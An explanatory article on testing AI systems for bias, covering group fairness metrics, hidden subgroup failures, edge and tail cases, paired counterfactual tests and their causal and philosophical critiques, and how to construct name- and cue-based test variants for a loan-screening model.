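# Scenario testing for bias in AI systems: counterfactual pairs, edge cases and tail risks

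## What average test scores leave out

Scenario testing is a way to look for unfair or harmful behaviour in an AI system. Testers build cases, run the system on them and check the output, instead of waiting for such cases to turn up in ordinary test data. They use it on classifiers that score people from tables of data (such as a credit model that uses income, debts and payment history), on models that analyse medical images, and on language models that rank CVs or answer questions about a patient. Scenario testing supplements the standard way of measuring these systems.

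In the standard procedure, developers divide their labelled examples into three parts. They train the model on the largest part, use another to choose settings, and keep the rest for a final test. The model's accuracy is the share of this held-out test set that it gets right. The procedure takes little effort, is repeatable, and detects models that have merely memorised their training data. But the test cases come from the same pool as the training cases. If the pool contains few applicants over 70, a test set drawn from it at random will too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that held-out data often contain the same biases as the training data, so the score can overstate real-world performance, and that a single number gives developers little help in finding where a model fails.

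### Comparing groups

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, that should not by itself change a decision. Deleting it from the data does little to remove its influence, because other features, such as a first name or postcode, often predict it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these features redundant encodings. Auditors therefore usually compare results between groups. A fairness measure that compares group averages is called a group metric.

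The simplest group metric, demographic parity, compares selection rates. It holds when $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$ is the same for every group $a$, where $\hat{Y}=1$ is a favourable decision and $A$ is the protected attribute. Groups with equal selection rates can still be treated very unequally. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan, and in each group 50 would repay. The lender has plenty of past data on group A and approves exactly the 50 who would repay. It has little data on group B and approves 50 people more or less at random, 25 of whom would repay. Both selection rates are 50%, but a creditworthy applicant from group B is half as likely to be approved as one from group A.

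Comparing error rates reveals the difference. Equalized odds requires the approval rate $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=y)$, where $Y$ is the true outcome, to be the same across groups, both for people who would repay and for people who would not. The lender in the loan example fails this requirement because it approves all of group A's repayers but only half of group B's, and none of group A's defaulters but half of group B's. Equal opportunity, a weaker version, compares only the people who would repay.

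In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. It was right for 87% of White patients and 83% of Black patients, a modest gap. But it missed 57% of the enlarged hearts among White patients and 40% among Black patients. Among patients without the condition, it raised false alarms for about 6% of White patients and 11% of Black patients. Which group is worse off depends on which kind of error matters more.

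All these metrics use only three facts about each person: the decision, the true outcome and the group. Hardt and colleagues proved that two decision processes can therefore produce identical figures on every such metric, even when people would judge the processes quite differently.

### Two ways an average hides bias

A model tested on 10,000 cases might have an error rate of 40% for one group of 100 people and 4% for everyone else. It would make 40 errors on the group and 396 on the other 9,900 cases, for an overall error rate of 4.36%, compared with 4.00% if the group had fared like everyone else. With 10,000 cases, an error rate near 4% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 points either way, so a developer looking only at the total would have no reason to suspect a problem. Even if the model were wrong about every member of the group, the overall rate would stay below 5%.

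Splitting the score by group reveals this problem only if someone knows which group to split by and has enough cases from it, and in medicine often nobody does. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification" for such unrecognised subsets and measured performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important ones. In their X-ray data, Bissoto and colleagues found that accuracy for men and women differed by one percentage point. When they had an algorithm sort the 22,281 test images into 15 clusters, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%. Part of that spread is less alarming because the share of patients with an enlarged heart varied from 8% to 61% between clusters, which by itself changes accuracy, and because the algorithm sorted the images partly by the model's own predictions, which makes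 large gaps easier to find. But the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, which does not depend on how common the condition is, still ranged from 0.67 to 0.89. Even basic splits are rarely reported. A review cited by Bissoto and colleagues found that results by race or ethnicity were reported for fewer than 4% of AI medical devices approved in the US, and results by age group for fewer than 19%.

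Bias can also vanish from an average when it runs in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for each of two jobs, and a screening model approves them at these rates:

| | Women approved | Men approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 40% | 60% | −20 points |
| Care job | 60% | 40% | +20 points |
| Both jobs | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The model satisfies demographic parity exactly, but only because an advantage for other women offsets the disadvantage for women who applied to the warehouse. More data would not help. A larger sample of the small group in the earlier example would give a more precise estimate of its error rate, but the zero in the bottom row stays zero at any sample size.

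Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, found much the same pattern in real job advertisements. They gave six mid-sized language models 332,044 postings from an Indian government job portal and asked each model to pick one of two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X or Ms. X. Llama-3.1 picked the woman for 31% of construction and extraction jobs and 50% of personal care and service jobs. The researchers then adjusted each model's decision threshold until women received exactly half of the callbacks overall. They measured the remaining difference across occupations with the dissimilarity index, the share of women's callbacks that would have to move to other occupations to match the spread of men's. The index is 20% in the two-job example above and was between 21% and 38% in the experiment. At these thresholds, five of the six models also steered women towards lower-paid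 jobs. Some of the models were erratic. Reversing the order of "Mr." and "Ms." in the prompt moved one of them from picking the woman 1% of the time to nearly 100%. But the order barely affected Llama-3.1, which still had an index of about 25%.

Changes over time can cancel in the same way. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, measured how often language models prefer a stereotyped answer before and after compression, which shrinks a model to make it cheaper to run. One compression method raised the preference by about 6 points on examples about men and lowered it by about 4 on examples about women, with almost no change overall. Another lowered it by 53 points for the occupation "secretary", while the total changed by 2 points. The secretary figure is based on few examples, and its 95% interval ranges from a fall of 14 points to a fall of 78,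 but even a 14-point fall is much larger than the overall change.

Averaging over several models can also hide bias, because scores above and below neutral cancel out. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), a test of Dutch language models for bias about LGBTQ+ people, reports a mean score of 50.53%, where 50% is neutral, but RobBERT scored 62.87% and Fietje-2 46.83%. One way to avoid cancellation is to add up the sizes of the differences and ignore their direction. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) does this for pairs of tweets with the same meaning in two dialects of English. The total doesn't show which dialect is treated worse, so a tester also needs the average that keeps the direction of the differences.

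### Edge cases, long tails and fat tails

Discussions of what averages miss often use the terms "edge case" and "tail" loosely. An edge case is an input at or beyond the limits of what developers designed a system for or trained it on. The term is most established in work on self-driving cars, but even there definitions differ. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) defines it as a novel or rare situation that still needs specific design attention. Philip Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, includes anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. For example, construction workers are not rare, but Koopman's team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

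The long tail consists of many kinds of input that are each rare but together common. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows why it is hard to test for. Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and testers drive it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the testers see every kind about ten times and can fix them all. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the car meets surprises just as often, but the testers see only about 1% of the kinds. Fixing all of those improves the car from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

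A distribution of losses has a fat tail when very large losses are likely enough to dominate the total. The AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* contrasts shark attacks, where no single attack can account for much of the overall toll, with forest fires, where a few enormous ones may burn most of the area lost. If a system makes a thousand errors that cost $200 each and one that costs $5 million, the single error accounts for 96% of the damage. An average over a sample that misses that error would be far too low.

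Much of the confusion comes from different uses of the term "long tail". The AI Safety Book describes forest fires as "long-tailed", and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) uses "long tail events" for rare events with extreme impact. *The Devil is in the Tails* (2023) notes that computer scientists often use "long-tailed" to mean only that some classes have many more examples than others. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes long tails from heavy tails, and adds that not every rare case is difficult, even if developers never saw it.

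One case can have any of these properties without the others:

- A CV in French is an edge case for a hiring model that its developers trained only on English. In Montreal it is also an everyday input, and a mistake costs one person one interview.
- A former lighthouse keeper who applies for an accounting job belongs to the long tail of occupations. If the rest of the CV is ordinary, the model may handle it perfectly well.
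- A bank's fraud model wrongly flags a common surname, and an automatic rule then freezes the accounts of everyone who has it. The input was routine, but the loss belongs in the fat tail.

### Where constructed tests come from

Social scientists built test cases like these well before anyone needed them for AI. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers fictitious applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, and count the replies. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 study is a classic example, and *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) is a recent large one by economists. A paired test applies the same design to a model. The tester gives the model two inputs that differ only in how they signal a protected attribute, and compares the answers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) did this with résumés for thirteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo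 favoured the man in 1,750 pairs and the woman in 827, a net gap of 1.92 percentage points.

The other source is software engineering. In behavioural (or "black-box") testing, an engineer checks what a program does with chosen inputs without looking at its code. Metamorphic testing extends this to programs whose correct output nobody knows. The engineer changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect and checks whether it did. In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues combined these ideas in CheckList, which tests language systems in three ways. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one person's name for another. A directional test makes a change that should push the output one way. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make a sentiment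 score more positive.

Models with excellent benchmark scores failed many of these tests. Swapping names changed the prediction of Google's commercial sentiment model in 15.1% of cases and Amazon's in 9.1%. A question-answering model with a benchmark score of 93.2 out of 100 was given sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. It wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. For "secretary" the bias was reversed, and the model wrongly picked the woman in 60.5% of cases and the man in 4.0%. The models are long obsolete, but the paper's warning about reading too much into a pass still applies. The commercial systems passed a simple check with sentences like "I am a black woman", and the researchers concluded only that they were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

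Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) observe in *BehaviorBox* that CheckList also depends on a tester thinking of the failure first. Searches for unlisted biases and small groups are meant to remove that dependence. In these searches, an algorithm proposes slices (subsets of cases that share a describable feature) on which a model does unusually badly. Directed search uses the results of earlier tests to steer later ones towards failure. Random testing may instead use almost all of its budget on safe cases that reveal nothing, as DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains. Tail estimation uses statistics to estimate how frequent or severe the worst outcomes are likely to be, including outcomes more extreme than any the tests produced.

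## Two meanings of counterfactual fairness

A paired test answers a counterfactual question, meaning one about what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether an applicant would have got the loan as a member of another group. Researchers call a model "counterfactually fair" if its decision would be the same either way, but they use the phrase for two tests that can give opposite results. The tester changes only the protected attribute in an attribute swap, but in the causal test also changes whatever the attribute would have affected in the person's life, such as exam scores or income.

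### The causal definition

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced the term in its causal sense. Their test needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each recorded fact about a person arises from other recorded facts and from background factors that nobody recorded. Write $A$ for the protected attribute, $X$ for the other recorded facts, $U$ for the background factors and $\hat{Y}$ for the output of the system under test. The system is counterfactually fair if, for every person with $X=x$ and $A=a$, every output $y$ and every other value $a'$ of the attribute,

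$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a}=y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'}=y \mid x, a)$$

Here $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the output after the tester sets the attribute to $a'$ and updates everything that depends on it, holding $U$ fixed. Both sides describe the same person, so both condition on the same recorded facts, $x$ and $a$. The formula uses probabilities because those facts may not determine $U$ exactly.

Computing the right-hand side takes three steps:

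1. Infer the person's background factors from the recorded facts.
2. Change the attribute.
3. Recompute everything the attribute affects, ending with the system's output.

Suppose a score $X$ equals $U + 2A$, where $A$ is 0 or 1, and a model outputs $X$. A person with $A=0$ and $X=5$ has $U=5$. Setting $A$ to 1 and recomputing $X$ gives $5+2=7$, so the output moves from 5 to 7 and the model fails the causal test. In an attribute swap, the tester changes $A$ to 1 but leaves $X$ at 5, so the output stays at 5 and the model passes. Any model that does not use $A$ as an input will pass an attribute swap, however much its other inputs depend on $A$.

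The disagreement can also go the other way. A model that outputs $X-2A$ removes the two points that the attribute added:

| Model's output | The person as recorded (A = 0, X = 5) | After the attribute swap (A = 1, X = 5) | After the causal change (A = 1, X = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| X − 2A | 5 | 3 | 5 |

This model fails the swap and passes the causal test. Kusner and colleagues give a more realistic case. An insurer notices that drivers of red cars have more accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. If the insurer prices on colour alone, it overcharges that group. If it adds race to the model, a linear regression lowers the group's predicted risk to offset its preference for red cars, and the price depends only on aggression. Swapping the race attribute changes the price only in the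 corrected model, so the test would flag that model and miss the biased one.

The causal test is harder to defend when the attribute does affect the outcome. The same researchers used records of 21,790 US law students to predict first-year grades, assuming that race and sex had distorted the students' earlier grades and test scores. A standard model with every feature had a root-mean-square error of 0.873. Dropping race and sex raised it to 0.894, and two models built to satisfy the causal definition had errors of 0.918 and 0.929. The loss of accuracy was small here but could be larger elsewhere. For example, a business owner may be more likely to default because local customers are prejudiced. A counterfactually fair score ignores that extra risk, although the risk is real and the owner may end up in debt. Silva (2024), who helped develop the definition, concedes this in *Counterfactual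 Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, but replies that governments and charities could share the cost of failure with the applicant.

Testers prefer attribute swaps mainly because a swap needs no causal model, only an edit and two runs of the system. They can then average the size of the change in output over many people to get a single figure for the system.

### From data tables to text

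In a table, the tester edits one column. In a text, group membership may appear in a single word or run through the whole passage. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, started with single words. A classifier for toxic comments gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They defined counterfactual token fairness (a token is a unit of text, here usually a word) as a limit on such differences. For a chosen list of identity words, replacing one with another must not change the score by more than a set amount $\epsilon$:

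$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original comment, $x'$ the edited one and $f$ the classifier's score.

Garg and colleagues trained classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and compared three remedies. "Blindness" replaces every identity word with the same placeholder. Augmentation adds edited copies of the training comments with their original labels. Logit pairing penalises the classifier during training when a comment and its edited copy get different raw scores. Blindness and logit pairing both reduced the gap without lowering accuracy. But blindness guarantees equal scores only when two texts differ solely in words on the list. "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" also differ in their last word, so a classifier can still score them differently after the first word is replaced. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extended the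 method to texts with several identity words.

Garg and colleagues made clear that they edited words, not people's identities. Later work often drops this distinction. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2017 definition but describes counterfactual fairness as unchanged output for inputs that are identical except for the attribute. The model that outputs $X$ in the example above is fair by this standard but not by the 2017 one. The two standards differ widely for CVs. Changing "James" to "Emily" shows how a model reacts to a name, but it leaves out the career breaks and part-time jobs that might also have been different if James had been a woman, so a model that penalises those can pass.

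### Open-ended answers

A chatbot's advice has no single score to compare, and two good answers to the same question rarely use the same words. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore compare what the answers do. They write two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, that differ only in how they describe a person's race or gender. $H(Y)$ stands for the substance of an answer $Y$: its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. A model is counterfactually invariant if, for every such behaviour $h$,

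$$p(H(Y)=h \mid x) \approx p(H(Y)=h \mid x')$$

The paper starts from the causal formula, but because the two prompts share all their other content, this is an attribute swap.

Nobody can compute $H$ directly, so for training Demir and colleagues used a reward model, a second model that scores answers for quality. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. They found that the reward model was biased: it gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt mentioned a man or a white person. This does no harm if every answer to a prompt gets the same bonus, because their training algorithm only compares answers to the same prompt. But if the reward model gives higher scores to, for example, a warm tone for one group and a plain list for another, the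 language model learns to answer the two groups differently.

Their most successful remedy scores both sets of answers under the same prompt. Suppose the answers written for a woman average 6 points under her prompt. The researchers take the answers written for a man, change the words that refer to him to refer to a woman, and score those answers under her prompt too. If they average 8, the man has been getting better answers, and the model is trained to close the 2-point gap. They then repeat the comparison under the man's prompt. Any bonus that a prompt adds to the scores raises both averages equally, so it doesn't affect the gap.

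The researchers built about 2,500 pairs of prompts and tested this on a small model, Qwen3-4B, which they had first trained on conversations that never mentioned people. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more helpful but also more biased. The resulting model had the largest gap between groups on a benchmark of yes/no decisions and the lowest marks for its free-text answers, which three other AI models judged. The new method got the highest marks for free text and was about as helpful. Every remedy tested, including this one, slowed the growth of bias during training, but none kept it as low as it had been at the start.

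One of the weaker remedies pushed the model to give each next word the same probability under both prompts. This worked well on benchmarks with fixed answer choices, but the model's free-text answers began alike and then diverged, with stray phrases about the person's group. A tester who used only the fixed-choice benchmarks would have missed this.

### Can race or sex change on its own?

US courts have described discrimination in terms very close to an attribute swap. Phenomenal World (2019) quotes a decision, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and all else had been equal. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 ruling on sex discrimination in which the Supreme Court told courts to "change one thing at a time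 and see if the outcome changes". But the federal employment statute also forbids decisions in which race or sex was one motivating factor among several, as *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) points out.

Some philosophers and legal scholars think the whole approach is mistaken because "all else equal" makes no sense for race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that a swap isolates race only if race is nothing more than its signs, such as skin colour or a name. Most academics say they see race instead as the product of a history that includes slavery, immigration law and segregated schools and housing. If they are right, changing the sign also changes what the rest of the file means. A degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, may suggest one thing next to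 the name Jamal and another next to Greg. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that a measured difference cannot establish discrimination without a moral judgement about what fair treatment requires, given what the categories are.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to causal models, which assume modularity, meaning that one can change a single cause without disturbing the other mechanisms. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap vanished within departments. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into. The usual causal diagram has an arrow from sex to admission, which stands for discrimination, and a second path from sex to admission through choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this treats sex as a bodily trait that causes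 social patterns. In their view, many of those patterns are part of what it is to be a woman in that society, so the diagram is wrong to show them as effects of sex.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They treat "changing someone's race" as shorthand for several more specific changes, some of which are feasible. Randomising the names on job applications, for instance, changes how employers perceive an applicant's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reply that nobody can say what perceiving race means without first saying what race is. They add that the test's verdict may depend on which imagined world the tester picks as most similar to the real one. They don't reject counterfactuals outright, but they want testers to state which view of race or gender they adopt, whom they consulted about it, and why they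 hold everything else about the person fixed.

Mossé and colleagues offer a more developed reply. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object because it is red, even though nobody can change the object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade, say from crimson to cyan. They propose that race relates to names, ancestry, schooling and so on as red relates to crimson. If so, there is nothing odd about being unable to change one without the other. The reply works only if the different ways of making the change have nearly the same effect on the outcome, and they may not. For example, if changing the name on a CV cut callbacks by a third and changing the college did nothing, there would be no single "effect of race" to report.

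For someone testing a model, the objection affects how to describe a result more than how to measure it. If a loan decision changes with the applicant's name, the model is reacting to names, which is a defect on any theory of race. The critics have a stronger case when the model passes, because it may still penalise postcodes, colleges or career paths that are bound up with race. This could matter in court. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. If researchers do equate the two, their studies can be used to discredit a claim of discrimination as well as to support one. The objection applies more strongly to the causal test than to the swap, because the causal test needs an explicit equation for how race affects everything else.

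### Does the causal definition reduce to demographic parity?

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that causal modelling adds little to a comparison of group averages. Half of their argument is sound in simple cases. If a model's output depends only on background factors, and those factors have the same distribution in every group, then the outputs have the same distribution too, which is demographic parity. This gives testers an easy check. In the earlier example, $X=U+2A$ is on average 2 points higher in one group, so a model that outputs $X$ can't be counterfactually fair.

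The other half of the argument, that parity implies counterfactual fairness, has a simple counterexample. Suppose half of all women and half of all men have some trait that sex doesn't affect. A model approves the women who have the trait and the men who don't. It approves half of each group, but every decision would flip if the person's sex were different.

Rosenblatt and Witter avoid such cases by choosing the causal model themselves. They take the output of any model that satisfies parity, define it as the background factor $U$, and predict from $U$. Since $U$ by definition doesn't depend on the attribute, changing the attribute doesn't change the prediction. Silva objects that this only relabels the output and reveals nothing about the people involved. The proof is valid if analysts may pick any causal model they like, but then even the model in the counterexample counts as fair, so the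 test has no content.

Silva's own counterexample shows why the choice matters. A model outputs how many standard deviations a person's exam score lies above the average for their sex. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, the outputs have the same distribution in each and parity holds. For a woman who scores 2, counterfactual fairness depends on whether she would have stood equally far above the men's average had she been a man. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a person's standing as a woman and as a man. If $\rho=1$, she would score 2 again and the model is counterfactually fair. If $\rho=0.5$, her expected score would be $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.5^2} \approx 0.87$, and the model is not counterfactually fair. No one can observe the same person both ways, so we cannot learn $\rho$ from any data set or experiment.

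Silva is right about equivalence, but the result of a causal test can depend on an assumption that nobody can check, as Kusner and colleagues acknowledged from the start. Testers should therefore report the equations they used along with the result, and ideally the results under rival equations as well.

### When the answer should change

Both tests treat a changed output as a fault, even when the change is appropriate. Kasirzadeh and Smart observe that many researchers accept the use of race or gender for some medical purposes, such as prostate cancer screening. If a 60-year-old man asks a chatbot which cancer screenings to consider, the answer should mention prostate screening. If the tester changes "man" to "woman" and the answer stays the same, the model passes the test but gives bad advice.

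Toxicity has similar cases. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that scored them equally would be wrong about one of them. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected these pairs to be rarer among harmless comments, so they analysed harmless and toxic comments separately and concentrated on the harmless ones.

The causal definition allows more precise exceptions. Kusner and colleagues describe a version in which the modeller marks some causal paths as acceptable. In the Berkeley example, a modeller who thinks applicants choose their departments freely would let sex affect admission through that choice and forbid any other influence. A modeller who thinks that girls are steered away from certain subjects would forbid the path through department choice too. The mathematics works equally well with either view and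 doesn't determine which is right.

Demir and colleagues handle the problem by labelling each pair of prompts before training. A pair is "invariant" if both versions should get the same answer, "dependent" if a correct answer needs the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either approach is acceptable. To label a pair dependent, the annotator must name the specific content that should differ. When the researchers trained on a mixture of all three kinds but applied their remedy only to the invariant pairs, answers to the dependent pairs kept their quality. The labels are matters of judgement, and the team says people could reasonably contest them. It plans to release the prompts but not its scoring rubrics, to avoid presenting its own view of when group membership matters as the correct one.

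## How paired test examples are written

Writing an attribute swap takes six steps. The tester chooses a decision, such as whether to approve a loan, writes a base case in which the protected attribute should not matter, and chooses a cue (the wording that signals group membership). The tester then produces the variants, checks that only the cue differs between them, and sets the expected result before running the model.

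### The decision and the base case

Suppose a lender wants to test a language model that screens personal loan applications. The lender asks the model for a yes or no and an interest-rate tier from 1 (best) to 5, so that two answers are easy to compare. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two outputs. The tier can reveal unequal treatment among applicants the model approves. The form of the question also matters. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an audit in which switching between rating and ranking had effects comparable to those of changing the names.

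The tester then writes the base case:

> The applicant requests $9,000 to replace a car. The applicant earns $48,000 a year from a job held for four years. Debt payments take 39% of income. The credit history covers seven years and includes one payment 30 days late.

The text contains no name, pronoun, age, address or school. Morla and colleagues wrote 48 profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage under similar rules and screened them automatically for signs of gender or age. The screen once wrongly flagged "40-year-old" in a description of a parking structure. A real CV is much harder to neutralise because its prose can reveal a person's group even with the identifying details removed.

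The application is also meant to be borderline. If the applicant earned $200,000 and had no debts, almost any model would approve the loan under every name, and the test would not reveal any bias. Writing a good borderline case takes knowledge of the field. An underwriter who reviewed Morla and colleagues' lending profiles gave them 4.33 out of 5 for realism but 2.92 for containing enough information to decide. The reviewer of the triage profiles objected to the decision itself, because triage sets priorities and does not turn patients away.

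### Choosing the cue

A tester can signal race with an explicit statement, a name, a dialect or the user's earlier conversations. Most studies use one of these cues and treat the result as the model's response to the group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* by running 14.8 million prompts on Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

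They began with 501 questions from people seeking advice on whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for or whether an employer had broken the law. By varying the details, they expanded these to 14,440 questions, none of which should have a different answer for a different race or gender. The models had to reply with a yes, a no or a number. The researchers added four types of cue:

- **Names:** a line of stored "memory" gave the user's first name. The names came from three published sources, with 50 from each source for every combination of race (Black or White) and gender.
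- **Explicit statements:** the memory line described the user, for example as a Black male, in one of 23 wordings.
- **Past conversations:** the question followed a chat that someone from the group had really had with a language model. These came from two collections.
- **Dialect:** GPT-5 nano translated the question into African American Vernacular English. This cue signalled race only.

For each question, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without any cue. They then correlated these shifts between different cues for the same group. The averages for race were:

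| Cues compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Past conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Past conversations and other types of cue | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other types of cue | 0.49 |

The shifts for Black names and White names also had a correlation of about 0.99, so most of what the lists have in common is the effect of adding any name at all. This makes the 0.99 between the lists less reassuring. The choice of cue affected the answers more than the choice of race did. Across all types of cue, the correlation was 0.98 between the two races under the same cue and only 0.66 for one race under different cues.

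The gap between groups, which matters most to an auditor, was also unstable. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender. The researchers took the majority direction within each combination as a reference. A single cue led to a conclusion that differed from the reference in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Dialect results differed from the reference in six of the nine combinations and past-conversation results in five, while name results rarely did.

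These percentages reflect the direction of each gap but not its size, and the gaps were mostly small. The ratio of Black to White outcomes always stayed between 0.92 and 1.08, and with this many prompts even a 1% difference can be statistically significant. The reference is also questionable in places. For healthcare advice from GPT-5.2, five of eight cue measurements disagreed with it. But using a weighted average of the cues as the reference gave the same two percentages.

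One reason for the instability is that models often don't infer the group from the cue. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit statement, 9% to 36% from a name (depending on the list), 10% from dialect and less than 1% from past conversations. Another reason is that cues change more than the apparent group. Past conversations made the prompts several times longer and much more positive in tone. OLMo2 never identified a Black user from dialect, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in those of the other two models, apparently because it was reacting to the wording itself. These gaps are still a problem for people who write that way, but they don't show how the model would treat a Black user who writes standard English.

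*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues on seven models and also found that the choice of cue could change conclusions about bias, although the cues were highly correlated overall. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each one separately. For the loan application, a name is the obvious first choice because every real application has one. A chatbot that people consult in their own words also needs a dialect test.

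### What else a name signals

The tester could put the name Anne Baker on one copy of the application and Ebony Robinson on the other. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate 30 names, including these two, and the volunteers identified the intended race every time. But they also judged the Black names to be lower-class in 56% of ratings and the White names in none. In 95% of ratings of the Hispanic names, they assumed the person was born abroad. The panel was small and recruited by the researchers, but the differences were large. If the model rejects only Ebony Robinson's application, the cause may be the race her name suggests, the class it suggests, or both.

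Names also suggest age. One of the lists that Tonneau and colleagues used includes Bessie, Mattie and Minnie as names for Black women. Another includes Jamiya and Taniyah, which most readers would assume belong to women born generations later. The first list's names for White men include Shlomo, Stavros and Niall, which also suggest religion or foreign origin.

Unlike human readers, language models process text in tokens, and a common name may be a single token while a rarer one takes several. Among the 60 names used in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), those split into several tokens were concentrated among Asian, Black and Hispanic names. An (2025), in *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, found that demographic associations and tokenisation both contributed to differences in how models treated names.

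Name lists validated for race solve part of the problem, but they may still be unbalanced on class. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose first names that were far more common in one racial group than the other in Massachusetts birth records, and the sociologist Michael Gaddis later tested which race people perceive from such names. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) found a class imbalance when it sorted the names in its pool by the education of the mothers who typically choose them. The highest education band included 11 of the 18 names from one racial group and none of the 14 from the other.

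A tester could match names on class by picking ones that equally educated mothers choose. However, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), drawing on Gaddis's work, reports that people perceive the names favoured by highly educated mothers as less strongly tied to race. Matching on class can therefore weaken the racial signal that the test depends on.

Several names per group are needed because any one name may have associations of its own. Suppose a model scores applicants out of 100 and has no bias between groups, but each name shifts the score by its own random amount, with a standard deviation of 4 points. With $k$ names per group, the difference between the group averages has a standard deviation of

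$$4\sqrt{2/k}$$

This is 5.7 points with one name per group, 2.5 with five and 0.8 with 50. Running a thousand more applications under the same two names would not reduce the 5.7-point figure.

Combining first names with surnames helps less than the number of full names suggests. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) gets about 500 full names per group this way, but its White male names come from only 19 first names and 26 surnames. Some of those surnames, such as Stoltzfus and Yoder, are typical of Amish and Mennonite families. Averaging over more names also doesn't remove associations that a whole group shares, such as when most of the Black names suggest a lower class.

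### Producing the variants

The simplest template, such as a loan application with a blank for the name, keeps everything else identical. Editing existing text or data is harder because changing one detail can make others implausible or inconsistent. Using a word list to replace "gay" with "straight" turns "came out as gay at 19" into "came out as straight at 19", which describes almost nobody. In a table, changing the sex column to "female" may leave "husband" in the next column, so the two no longer match.

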